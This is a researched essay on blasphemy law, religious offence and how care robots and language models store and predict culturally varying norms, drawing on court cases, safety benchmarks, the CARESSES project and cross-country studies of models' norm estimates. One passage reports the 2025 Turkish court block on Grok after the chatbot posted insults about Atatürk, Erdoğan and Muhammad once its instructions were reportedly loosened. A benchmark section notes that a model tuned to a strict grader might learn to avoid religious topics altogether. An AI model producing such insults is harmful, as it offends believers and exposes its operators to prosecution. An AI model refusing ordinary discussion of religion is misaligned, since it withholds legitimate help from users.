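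The existence of a blasphemy law is also weak evidence of how it is used. The laws in Pakistan, Barbados, and Trinidad and Tobago all date from British rule. Pew Research Center found that nobody in the two Caribbean countries faced criminal penalties under these laws in 2019, while the number of charges in Pakistan rose that year.

In India, the offence depends on the speaker's state of mind. Section 299 of the criminal code covers deliberate and malicious acts intended to outrage religious feelings. India's Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the section in 1957 and held that it does not cover unwitting or careless insults. In 2026 a lawyer filed a complaint under section 299 about four posts on X, which she said had outraged her feelings and those of other Hindus. Asianet Newsable reports that she also alleged a deliberate and malicious intention, which she needed to do because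 her outrage was evidence only of the posts' effect.

Religious leaders might not draw the line in the same place. When fake videos of the Golden Temple in Amritsar circulated, the SGPC's president warned that even unintentional sharing can amplify harm, according to Hindustan Times' *SGPC raises alarm over AI videos of Golden Temple, seeks action*.

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted several times that a state may restrict or punish insults to religion. *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994) concerned a film similar to the one in the lounge. An art cinema in Innsbruck had planned to show *Das Liebeskonzil*, a satire in which a senile God, a feeble-minded Christ and a lascivious Virgin Mary bargain with the Devil to punish humanity with syphilis. The cinema had announced what the film was about, and only paying adults and older teenagers could attend. At the Catholic diocese's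 request, a prosecutor brought proceedings for disparaging religious doctrines, and the Austrian courts seized the film and later ordered it forfeited.

The European judges ruled by six votes to three that there had been no violation of freedom of expression. The majority accepted that the authorities had acted to keep the religious peace in Tyrol, where 87 per cent of the population was Catholic, and to protect believers from unwarranted attacks on their faith. It therefore counted the offence of people who would never have entered the cinema. The dissenting judges replied that the audience had chosen to come and could have found out beforehand what the film contained.

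An Austrian court fined a woman €480 for suggesting, in seminars at an institute of the right-wing Freedom Party, that Muhammad was a paedophile because of his marriage to Aisha. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that this did not violate her right to freedom of expression. It agreed with the Austrian courts that she had made a value judgement without enough basis in fact and had not tried to contribute to a serious debate. The courts thought she was trying to show that Muhammad was not worthy of worship, which is an odd way to describe an insult to Islam, since Muslims worship only God.

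The Court did not hold in either case that a state must have such a law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took a much stricter view of these laws in its General Comment 34 (2011). It considers blasphemy laws, and other bans on showing disrespect for a religion, incompatible with the Covenant, except for laws against advocating religious hatred in a way that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Austria is a party to both treaties, so the €480 fine was compatible with one and would be very hard to defend under the Committee's reading of the other. The Committee's comments carry authority, but they don't bind states as a judgment does.

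The Rabat Plan of Action, which a group of experts adopted at a UN meeting in 2012, lists six things to examine when deciding whether speech is incitement: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. Negligence or recklessness does not count as intent. Several of these factors also affected the verdict on "God must be asleep", but in the Plan they help a court decide whether someone is turning an audience against a group of people. As Humanists UK points out, the Plan also recommends that states repeal their blasphemy laws.

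Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in England and Wales in 2008. A law against stirring up religious hatred remains, and *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) quotes its section on recordings. To convict someone who has a recording and plans to play it, a court must find that the material is threatening and that the person intends to stir up religious hatred. The same law expressly allows people to ridicule and insult religions. The man who wants to watch a comedy in the lounge would clearly not be breaking it. His position would be a little less clear in Northern Ireland, where blasphemy is still a crime. Whether a machine should obey a blasphemy law at all is a separate question.

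### Courts, believers and audiences

Courts, religious bodies and neighbours judge the same act for different purposes, so they can disagree even when they all understand it. A judge may care mainly about public order, an imam or a priest about reverence, and neighbours about staying on good terms. Two recent disputes, one over a chatbot and one over a television series, show how much their judgments can differ.

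On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on content from Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X. The prosecutor's office objected to "offensive statements regarding Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet", according to the Turkish news site bianet. The Cyprus Mail reported that the authorities cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison, and that the legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz said the authorities had identified about 50 posts.

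Turkish law treats insulting the president and publicly denigrating religious values as separate offences. Insulting the president carries up to four years in prison. Denigrating religious values carries at most one year, and is a crime only if it could disturb the public peace. A filter that stopped Grok from saying anything about Muhammad would not have prevented the complaints about its remarks on Atatürk and President Erdoğan.

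Bianet described the order as a nationwide ban on Grok, but the Cyprus Mail and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* describe a block on some of its content. Grok was still accessible in Turkey when Global Voices published its article, and the transport minister said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary. The prosecutor had complained of insults to two statesmen and a prophet, but Grok's account on X announced that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it.

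The court could order the block without deciding who had blasphemed. Users had asked the provoking questions, xAI had reportedly changed the chatbot's instructions a few days earlier to allow politically incorrect answers, and the model had produced the words. Grok doesn't belong to a religion, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Under India's section 299, a prosecutor would have to find a person with a deliberate and malicious purpose, perhaps a user who had worked hard to get the model to produce the insult.

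The television dispute depended on the story around the offending scene. On 5 June 2026 Vinod Roshan D'Souza, who lives in Mumbai, complained about an episode of *Your Friends and Neighbours*, an American dark comedy on Apple TV+. Ramakrishnan reports in *Apple TV+ Refuses To Act On Complaint Over 'Blasphemous' Scene* that D'Souza objected to characters breaking into a church, stealing consecrated communion wafers and eating them with jam. Catholics believe that a consecrated wafer is the body of Christ, so within the story this is sacrilege. India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told the producers to examine the complaint and reply to D'Souza.

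Apple replied on 29 June that it had found no grounds for further action. It argued that the main characters are morally compromised, that the series portrays their actions critically, and that the scene was meant to show their flaws, not to hurt religious feelings. This resembles the defence of quotation, because Apple is claiming that the series shows sacrilege without endorsing it. D'Souza could accept all this and still think nobody should use the Eucharist for a joke. Catholic organisations in the United States had called for the scene's removal a year earlier.

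A machine that judged only a clip of the scene could not weigh Apple's defence, which depends on the rest of the series. But considering the whole work does not always help. Rathee portrayed his subjects admiringly throughout his video, and it still broke the SGPC's rule.

### What the datasets measure

Researchers have built few tests of how well AI models understand religious offence, and those that touch on it mostly measure something else. Some older studies measure hatred of believers. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (Albadi et al., 2019) describes a set of 6,000 Arabic tweets, of which crowdworkers judged 42.1 per cent hateful. The researchers found the tweets by searching for terms that refer to religious groups. Their definition of religious hate, quoted in *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), requires an intention to incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people,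 so a joke about God that didn't mention believers would not qualify. The guidelines for *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of social media comments, use one label for attacks on a person's religious affiliation, identity or beliefs. A system trained on that label would have trouble separating mockery of a doctrine from abuse of the people who hold it.

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes religious insult. Of the 2,514 Indonesian prompts in its main test set, 261 concern religions and beliefs, a category that also covers disrupted rituals, discrimination and conversion. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judges whether each answer insults a religion or belief in the Indonesian context, and whether it could offend believers if published. A "yes" on either question marks the answer as harmful. The second is easily met, since a calm explanation of why Christians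 and Muslims disagree about Jesus could offend somebody. A model tuned to pass might learn to avoid the subject.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices a problem that the user has not mentioned. It has 100 everyday requests for each of ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each request contains a hidden culturally sensitive detail. In an example from Türkiye, someone plans to throw away bread, which is considered disrespectful there. A quarter of the requests concern "Legal Landmines", a category that covers blasphemy laws as well as rules on photography, drugs, online speech and insults to monarchs.

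The score is the share of relevant answers in which the model explicitly recognised the sensitive detail. Every request contains such a detail, so the score doesn't measure how often a model reports an insult where there is none. A model could also get full marks for mentioning a blasphemy law even if it couldn't correctly predict whether the act would break that law or offend local believers.

Other benchmarks differ on whether law and custom belong together. *SafeWorld* (2024) treats cultural safety and legal safety as two dimensions, while *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) has a single category for encouraging acts that are taboo "by law or culture". *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a test in Bengali, leaves out debates about blasphemy, along with criticism of the political opposition and religious practices that are controversial but legal. This is sensible for a list of harms, since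 debating blasphemy is not in itself harmful, but it means the test cannot show how models handle such debates.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests how safely models answer children. Its rules for Pakistan penalise an answer that coaches a child to question Islam publicly, because blasphemy there carries a risk of execution and mob violence. A model can follow this rule using the fact that such questions are dangerous to ask in public, without predicting how believers would judge them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) focuses on people's values and includes four sample answers to whether the law should punish blasphemy. Two say yes, one because blasphemy offends God and defiles the whole community, the other because it weakens the faith that holds a nation together. Knowing which reason people find convincing may help to predict their view of the law, but not whether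 a particular joke would offend them.

Some researchers have models act as local experts. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) gives a model a regional persona and asks it to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a described image shows a given kind of harm. The researchers grouped Pakistan with the Middle East because of its religion but left Bangladesh and Indonesia, which also have Muslim majorities, in the South Asian group, a choice they acknowledge is not neutral. A single persona also gives only one opinion when a community may have several, as with the painting at Hamline.

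A direct test would keep the words fixed, such as "God must be asleep", and change the speaker, intent, audience, place and use one at a time. Researchers would then compare the model's predictions with the answers of many believers from each tradition, and record where those believers disagreed. Even writing the examples could be difficult. Azmi and colleagues first considered using GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to help write more test prompts, but the safety filters of both blocked the sensitive material, so they had to use another model.

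## How can a norm that varies by culture be written down for a machine?

An engineer who has learned what a community objects to must store it in a form that a program can match to the scene in front of the robot and that staff can correct later. "Muslims forbid images of Muhammad" would be a poor entry because it leaves out which Muslims object, in what circumstances, how strongly, and how anyone found out.

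### What the machine needs

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) argues that a robot needs a format for storing norms, a way to activate the right ones in each context, and a way to learn new ones. It defines a norm, much as Bicchieri does, as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context.

A written norm has to show whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden, and how strongly, since people distinguish between frowning on an act and forbidding it. Malle and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0 means forbidden, 0.5 permitted and 1 required. A separate figure, the norm's prevalence, is the share of the community that obeys it. Prevalence usually rises with strength, but when a norm is dying out, people may still demand it of others after many have stopped following it.

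In a robot's planning software, a required act becomes a goal, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal. Comparing every possible plan with every prohibition would take too much computing. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot should mainly follow the requirements for its current context, and ask for clarification when a goal is not among them. In the care home lounge, this shortcut could lead the robot to play the comedy without asking, because playing what residents request is one of its duties there.

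Activating the right norms is difficult because most norms apply narrowly. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A robot can collect clues until it is fairly sure what kind of scene it is in, then load the norms for that scene. Alternatively, each clue can activate its own norms without the robot having to classify the whole scene. The second method might work better in the lounge, where most of the residents may be watching a film while Mrs Khan prays in the corner.

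A robot that learns by watching people has to distinguish norms from things people want to do. On a hot day at the beach, it would see many people eating ice cream and many queueing for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everyone would rather be served immediately. Praise is a less helpful clue, because people rarely praise anyone for queueing.

Some learning methods infer what people value from their behaviour and the rewards it brings. Malle and colleagues object that a system trained this way in a classroom would classify the teacher as breaking the norms, because she does not behave like the students. Most such systems also learn how to act without storing each norm separately, so they cannot state a norm or detect a conflict between two. The researchers concluded that it was safest to write a starting set of norms by hand and let the robot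 add to and correct it.

### A record for one norm

An engineer could store each norm in the starting set as a record with seven fields. The table below shows the records for two norms, one about first names and one about the comedy.

The norm about first names comes from *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019). The paper contains a script in which a robot calls an older Hindu woman, Mrs Chakrabarti, by her first name. She looks annoyed, and the robot apologises and calls her "Auntie". Experts in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, wrote the script. According to an accompanying note, people in India consider it offensive to call older people by their first names. The norm about the comedy is an invented example in which a carer has asked twelve residents for their opinion.

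| Field | First names | Comedy in the lounge |
|---|---|---|
| Community | People in India | The twelve residents who use the lounge |
| Situation | Talking to an older person | Afternoon, with other residents present |
| Act | Calling the person by their first name | Playing a comedy that mocks a god, with the sound on |
| Status | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Strength | Strong ("offensive") | Mild ("frowned upon") |
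| Evidence | Experts' note on a script | A carer asked all twelve, and seven disapprove |
| Date | 2019 | October 2026 |

The entry on first names covers far more people, but the evidence for it is weaker because nobody has counted opinions. The situation it describes is also too broad, since an older woman's husband or an old schoolfriend may well call her by her first name without offending her.

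Other communities need their own records for the same act. In another script, from *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017), a robot calls a 75-year-old English woman "Dorothy" and she doesn't mind. The community field names the people who hold the norm, but the norm may bind other people too. Mrs Chakrabarti's norm about first names applies to a robot, and presumably to an English nurse.

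A record like this is useful only if the robot interprets the act correctly. Bruno and colleagues point out that sticking out one's tongue is rude in the United States but a formal greeting in Tibet. *Trait-based Module for Culturally-Competent Robots* therefore proposes storing interpretations separately from behaviour, knowledge and rules.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Most norms have exceptions, but the record for the comedy has no field for them. A defeasible rule applies by default, but not when there is an exception. For example, "Don't play a comedy in the lounge if it mocks a god" might not apply when everyone present has asked to see such a comedy.

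A strict logical rule cannot do this, because adding a condition to it never cancels its conclusion. If a strict rule forbids such films in the lounge, it still forbids them when everyone has asked for one.

This is a problem for the simplest way of writing a norm in logic, C → D(A), which means that if the context is C, act A has status D. Malle and colleagues say this formula has several unattractive properties for reasoning about duties. They offer an alternative, D(A, C), which assigns a status to an act and a context together. An engineer could then treat "the lounge" and "the lounge when everyone has asked for the film" as two contexts and give the film a different status in each.

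When two rules conflict, the program also has to decide which to follow. A common principle is to follow the more specific one, so an exception for unanimous requests would override the general ban. But suppose the manager has also ruled out comedies in the lounge for a week after a resident dies, and two days after a death, everyone in the room asks for the comedy. Neither the exception nor the mourning rule is more specific than the other, so the manager would have to rank them, and she may not think to do that until such a case comes up.

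The choice of default determines what happens when the robot lacks information. If its microphone is broken, a robot that plays the film only after hearing everyone agree will not play it, and the residents will miss an afternoon's entertainment. A robot that plays the film unless it hears an objection could play it while Mrs Khan is protesting.

### A first guess and a correction

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that started in 2017, worked out in detail how a care robot could combine hand-written cultural knowledge with learning. Its robots start from what the designers know about a person's cultural group, then adjust to the individual. For a trial in care homes, the team built separate knowledge bases for English, Indian and Japanese cultures, according to *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*. The single Indian knowledge base has to serve Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs and Christians,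 whose religious norms differ greatly.

Bruno and colleagues describe the store as having three layers. The general layer lists things that a robot might need to talk about or act on, such as prayer, breakfast foods and ways of greeting, without recording who prefers what. The designers tried to include items from as many cultures as possible, so that the robot's vocabulary would cover, for example, an English woman who sleeps on a tatami mat.

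Each item in the cultural layer has a "likeliness", an estimate of the probability that it holds for someone from that culture. Precise figures were hard to get, so the researchers used five levels: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Since even "very high" means only 0.7, the robot should never be certain of a habit because of someone's nationality. The personal layer stores what the robot has learned about its user. For example, playing sport might have a likeliness of 0.7 in the cultural layer for English people, but 0 in Dorothy's personal layer because she has said she plays none.

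The robot uses the cultural layer for its first guess. In the researchers' British example, waving has the highest likeliness value of the available greetings, so the robot waves. It also uses these values to decide what to ask. It picks the most likely item it has not yet asked about, and if that item depends on something more basic, it asks about the basic thing first. For example, it would ask whether Dorothy has breakfast before asking whether she drinks green tea at breakfast.

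Her answer goes into the personal layer and takes precedence over the cultural estimate. In *The CARESSES study protocol*, the robot used only cultural knowledge in the first week and also learned from the resident in the second.

A robot learns faster if one answer also improves its guesses about other things. Bruno and colleagues did this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one item changes the estimates for others. Their example network covered Italian, German and Japanese cultures. One of their examples is a woman from Alto Adige, a largely German-speaking province of Italy. The robot might start by assigning her a probability of 0.7 for the Italian profile and 0.3 for the German one.

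Suppose that 40 per cent of Germans and 5 per cent of Italians eat ham for breakfast, and that the same percentages eat cheese. The woman says that she eats ham. The German profile now has a weight of 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, and the Italian one 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. Dividing each by their total raises the probability of the German profile from 30 to 77 per cent. Her answer about ham also raises the estimated probability that she eats cheese, from about 16 to 32 per cent.

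Her answer about ham affects the robot's estimate about cheese only by changing its guess about her culture. If the robot had started out certain that she was Italian, it would have learned nothing about cheese from that answer. Bruno and colleagues also gave the Japanese profile a probability of zero in this example, so no number of Japanese habits could raise it.

Spreading answers in this way is riskier for questions about religious offence than for questions about breakfast. A resident might tell the robot that he enjoys jokes about priests. If the network treats this as a sign that he isn't religious, it will lower its estimate of the chance that jokes about God would offend him. But a devout Catholic may enjoy jokes about priests and be deeply hurt by jokes about God.

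The researchers tested the method on questionnaires from 124 Italians and 35 Germans, who had answered 122 questions about eating habits, sport, holidays and dealings with other people. No robot took part; a program chose the questions one at a time and looked up each person's answers. One version used the network and skipped detailed questions after a "no" to the basic one. It needed less than half as many questions to find half of a person's "yes" answers as a program that asked in random order.

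Skipping questions made the program miss some positive answers, because people are inconsistent. A man may say that he doesn't have breakfast and later say that he has coffee for breakfast. The program found every positive answer for only 35 per cent of the Italians and 26 per cent of the Germans. A version that treated each answer as uncertain evidence, counting "yes" as 0.8 instead of 1, performed about as well and found all the positive answers.

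The national profiles did not fit everyone. Many of the German participants had lived in Italy for a long time, and some of their answers were closer to the Italian profile. The program could shift towards the Italian profile for these participants, which a fixed German profile would not have allowed.

This is good evidence that a rough cultural guess reduces the number of questions needed about habits. It is weaker evidence about norms, because the researchers measured how quickly the program found things people said yes to. A robot trying not to offend anyone also has to find out what people object to, and those questions can be awkward. Asking Mrs Khan whether she would mind a film with jokes about God might itself upset her.

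First guesses can also offend before the person can correct them. In another of the project's scripts, the robot sensibly asks a Greek Cypriot woman whether to call her "Kyria Maria", but only after hugging her without asking. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* describes a robot that chats to a man about the war because he is British. The robot could correct its guess only if he said that the subject bored him, and he might be too polite to say so.

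In *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care*, Sgorbissa, Bruno and Recchiuto (2018) put care guidelines into a Pepper robot and tested it with an Indian "persona" whose habits it had to discover. Testing with a persona helps find software faults, but real residents will have preferences that no designer thought of.

### From a culture to a distance

Some norms are a matter of degree, such as how close to stand to someone when talking. In a 2013 experiment, participants placed a small humanoid robot called Nao where they thought it should stand to talk with them. Arab participants put it about 65 centimetres away and German participants about 85.

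Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, tried to use facts about a culture to calculate how far apart its people stand. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a country can be fairly individualistic rather than just individualistic or not. This suits cultural research, which often reports only that one group tends to stand further apart than another.

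The researchers started with the individualism scores of 110 countries, on a scale from 0 to 100 devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. A clustering program sorted the scores into a lower and a higher group, with each score belonging to both groups to some degree. They then wrote two rules: stand close if individualism is low, and stand far away if it is high. A country that belongs partly to both groups triggers both rules, and the program combines the results into one distance.

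In a simplified version, "close" means 65 centimetres and "far" means 85. Suppose a country belongs 25 per cent to the low group and 75 per cent to the high one. The robot's distance is then 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 85 = 80 centimetres. If the country belonged equally to both groups, the distance would be 75 centimetres.

The published version uses overlapping ranges of distances instead of single values, and finds the centre of the combined area. It gave 69.9 centimetres for the Arab countries' average score of 38 and 100.7 centimetres for Germany's score of 67. As in the experiment, the German distance is longer, but it is almost 16 centimetres too long, and the gap between the two groups is about 31 centimetres instead of 20. Bruno and colleagues nevertheless write that these results agree with the experiment.

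When the researchers added gender, the model gave a distance of 87.5 centimetres for an Arab man and 84.7 for a German woman, so the man's gender outweighed his culture. That result depends on how the researchers defined "close", "medium" and "far", because they had only the qualitative finding that men tend to stand further away than women.

A user can quickly correct these errors. The project's store pairs the distance setting with a question, "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?", and the user's answer is better evidence than anything the robot could calculate from a country's score.

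The method works for distance because a value in between is still a sensible distance. It would also work for volume or walking speed. It would not work for the comedy, because a robot that rated it 60 per cent forbidden would still have to either play it or not.

### What a yes-or-no rule loses

Suppose that 55 per cent of people in one community and 95 per cent in another disapprove of playing the comedy in a shared lounge. A robot that stores only the majority view will record "forbidden" for both. If it then assumes that each person disapproves, it will be wrong about 45 per cent of people in the first community and 5 per cent in the second. If it stored the percentages, it could calculate that asking people is much more worthwhile in the first community.

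It can also use the percentages to estimate the chance that someone in a group will disapprove. If three people from the first community are in the lounge and their opinions are independent, the chance that at least one of them disapproves is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91 per cent. In the second community it is over 99.9 per cent. The large difference between the communities when the man watches with one other person therefore becomes much smaller when he shows the film to a group.

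The number of people asked matters too. If the 55 per cent comes from 11 people out of 20, two more who don't mind would bring it down to 50 per cent, and there would be no majority to record. Two more answers would hardly change a result from 2,000 people.

A single number for a norm's strength hides disagreement, as the GSEN averages do. The record for the lounge could instead store how many residents gave each answer: two forbid the film, five frown upon it and five don't mind.

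The format that Malle and colleagues describe partly does this by attaching a confidence interval to the estimated strength. But an ordinary confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have estimated an average, not how much people disagree. Suppose that out of 100 people, half rate an act 0, for forbidden, and half rate it 0.5, for permitted. The average is 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.30. Asking more people would narrow the interval, even though the community would be just as divided.

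A yes-or-no entry is accurate for some norms. The Akal Takht's order against AI films about the Sikh gurus is categorical, whatever individual Sikhs think of it. An engineer could store the order as a rule and Sikhs' opinions as a distribution, and label each so the robot doesn't treat one as the other.

Someone still has to decide from the distribution whether the robot should play the film. That means deciding how many objections are too many, and whether two strong ones count for more than five weak ones. An engineer who writes "forbidden" instead also makes that decision, but the residents cannot see what threshold the engineer used.

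### Where hand-written norms break down

The number of situations grows faster than anyone can write rules for them. Five circumstances could change the verdict on "God must be asleep". If each had only three possible values, the sentence would have 3⁵, or 243, versions. Engineers can group many of them together, but the finding that most norms apply in only one scene suggests that grouping will cause mistakes.

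Exceptions add to the work because they can have their own exceptions. The manager may allow the comedy when everyone present has agreed, then find that one resident has dementia and agrees to everything. She can add a rule for him, but each addition makes it harder to predict how the rules will work together.

The date in each record shows which entries are old, but it isn't obvious what new evidence to collect. An engineer who watches what people do may drop a norm that some residents still care about a great deal. If she relies on complaints instead, she may keep a norm for years after most people have abandoned it.

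The hardest norms to write down are those that people follow but cannot describe. Few of the participants who placed the Nao robot could have said beforehand that they wanted it 65 or 85 centimetres away, but they could show the researchers where it should stand. Interviews and searches for written rules would miss many of these norms. Malle and colleagues note that signs stating norms are rare and that spoken instructions may be rarer still.

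### Adding a language model

A language model can do some of the work that made older systems laborious to build. The CARESSES designers wrote many of the robot's remarks by hand. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) describes a store of sentence fragments for the English culture, which the program joins automatically. A language model can word the same question in many ways and understand an answer that nobody anticipated.

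A model can also help to fill in the records. A carer might say, "Mr Patel's fine with that film as long as his wife isn't there." The model can turn this into a community of one, an act, a status and an exception, then prompt the carer to say whether the same applies to other films. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought machines could not yet recognise who was doing what, in which role and where. Current models can often do this from a description or a picture, but a mistake will still bring up the wrong norms.

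Many recent systems combine the two by keeping rules or records outside the model and adding the relevant ones to its prompt. In the lounge, the model could classify a film catalogued as "irreverent clerical farce" as probably falling under a rule about mocking religion, even though an exact search for "religious satire" would miss it.

A model does not follow a rule in its prompt as reliably as an ordinary program executes a line of code. It may misread the rule or give too much weight to something else in the conversation. For the few things a robot must never do, a separate program can check the chosen action before the robot carries it out. The check is dependable only for acts the program can identify, such as playing a particular film, and is much less dependable for "saying something disrespectful".

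A model can also fill gaps in the store with assumptions from its training. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) write in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that numerous studies have found language models biased towards a Western and Anglo-centric worldview. If the store has no entry on first names for Mrs Chakrabarti, the model may call her Purnima because using a first name is friendly in English. The evidence field can help if the system uses it to mark such an assumption as the model's guess and if the robot asks her before relying on it.

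## Do language models know the norms of different societies?

When a robot's store of norms has no entry for a situation, the robot must rely on what its language model learned in training. Current models predict quite accurately how people in the United States rate everyday behaviour. They are much less reliable at predicting whether people in one country will mind something more than people in another. A robot would need to know this before treating Mrs Chakrabarti differently from Dorothy.

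### Predicting American opinion

The best results come from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, which used American ratings of 555 scenarios. In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them overall than any of the 555 participants' ratings. That August, three newer models did almost as well: Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96 per cent.

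The contest favoured the models, however, because they had to estimate the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A participant who likes people singing on buses, but knows that most passengers don't, would have scored badly despite understanding the norm. The researchers reply that people giving such ratings mostly report what they think their society's standard is. This is plausible for belching in church, but less so for acts on which people knowingly disagree. Nobody asked the participants to estimate the average, so we can't tell how well they would have done.

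GPT-4.5 also made some surprising mistakes. It rated reading in church 2.73 on the scale from 0 to 9, while Americans rated it 6.43. Perhaps the model's estimate fits reading a novel, while the participants were thinking of prayer books. The models tended to make errors on the same scenarios, so a robot's designer could not expect to catch them by checking with a second model.

A model that correctly predicts disapproval may also be wrong about what people will do about it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions of how observers respond to a breach with people's own answers. The models disproportionately chose gossip and verbal confrontation, whereas people preferred restraint. In the lounge, such a model might correctly predict that a resident would dislike the comedy but wrongly predict that she would confront someone about it.

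### Two ways to get a difference wrong

Comparisons between countries used to focus on etiquette or controversial subjects. Ramezani and Xu (2023), for example, tested whether English-language models captured national differences in views on issues such as divorce and homosexuality. The GSEN survey made it possible to test models on ordinary behaviour in many more settings. Eriksson and colleagues (2026) named a society in the prompt and asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating its people would give each of the 150 situated behaviours. They asked for each estimate five times, for all 90 societies. They later ran the same test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

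A model can misjudge how much societies differ, or which of them is stricter. In a hypothetical example, people in Northland rate kissing on a bus +1 on average on GSEN's scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and people in Southland rate it −1. One model estimates +0.2 for Northland and −0.2 for Southland, which is the right order but a gap of 0.4 points instead of 2. Another estimates −1 for Northland and +1 for Southland, which is the right gap but in the wrong order. A robot using the first model's estimates would behave almost identically in both countries, while one using the second's would be strict with Northlanders and relaxed with Southlanders.

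With 90 societies, there are too many gaps to compare one by one, so Eriksson and colleagues used the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. For each behaviour, they divided the standard deviation of the model's 90 estimates by that of the 90 survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the estimates vary as much as the survey averages. A ratio below 1 indicates compression, meaning the model makes societies look more alike than they are. For Northland and Southland, the ratio is 0.2 for the compressed estimates and 1 for the reversed ones.

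To check the pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across the 90 societies for each behaviour. The correlation is 1 when the estimates rise exactly in line with the survey averages, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when the model tends to rate the stricter societies as more permissive.

The table gives both measures, averaged over the 150 behaviours, and two measures of how well the models did within each society.

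| Model | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Chance variation in who answered the survey makes societies look slightly more different than they are, but correcting for this raises the ratio of estimated to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models' estimates also correlated weakly with how strict each society was. Correcting for chance in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.3 means that the estimates account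 for only 9 per cent of the variation between societies.

The correlations within societies are much higher, but high correlations are easier to achieve there. People almost everywhere think shouting in a library is worse than talking at a party. A model that gave the same 150 estimates for all 90 societies would therefore correlate well with the ratings within each one, even if it had no information about how the societies differ. Likewise, a model could predict many of the ratings in the American study without any information specific to the United States.

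On average, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's ratings than 82 per cent of that society's respondents, by far the best result of the four models, yet it had the lowest correlation across societies. Its results ranged from beating 17 per cent of respondents in one society to 99 per cent in another. GPT-5, which beat almost every participant in the American study, beat only 55 per cent on average here. The two studies used different scenarios and recruited people differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model's success with Americans may not carry over to other countries.

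### Can an engineer stretch the differences?

If a model halves the differences between societies, doubling them again would probably make its estimates worse. A forecaster with only a vague idea of how societies differ makes the smallest errors by staying close to the worldwide average. If the forecaster's estimates correlate with the truth at 0.27, the average squared error is smallest when they vary 0.27 times as much as the truth. GPT-5's estimates had that correlation but varied 0.49 times as much as the survey results, so they were already too far apart for their accuracy. The calculation is rough, since both figures are averages over 150 behaviours, but it suggests that the robot needs better information about each society more than it needs larger differences between its estimates.

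Eriksson and colleagues could not determine why the compression occurs. The models may have learned little about individual societies, or they may have learned more than the prompts brought out. The models don't avoid large differences in general, since within a society they spread their ratings of the 150 behaviours 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the respondents did.

Newer models may do better. Eriksson and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 on the survey, although they used both to help prepare their paper. GPT-5.4 did not improve on GPT-5, but GPT-5 had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

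### Countries, languages and groups

The models' estimates tended to be more accurate for societies that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index. The correlation between development and error ranged from −0.52 for GPT-5.4 to −0.77 for Gemini. Other features of the survey data explain much of this apparent bias towards rich countries. The models made larger errors when a society's norms were unusual and when its average ratings differed little from one situation to another. After Eriksson and colleagues allowed for both features, development had only a small effect for GPT-5 and Gemini and no reliable effect for the other two models.

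These controls may remove too much, because more developed societies also tended to draw sharper distinctions between situations, and the analysis cannot fully separate the two. The size of the error matters more to a user than its cause. Depending on the model, correlations within societies averaged 0.86 to 0.91 in the group of mostly Western countries and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa.

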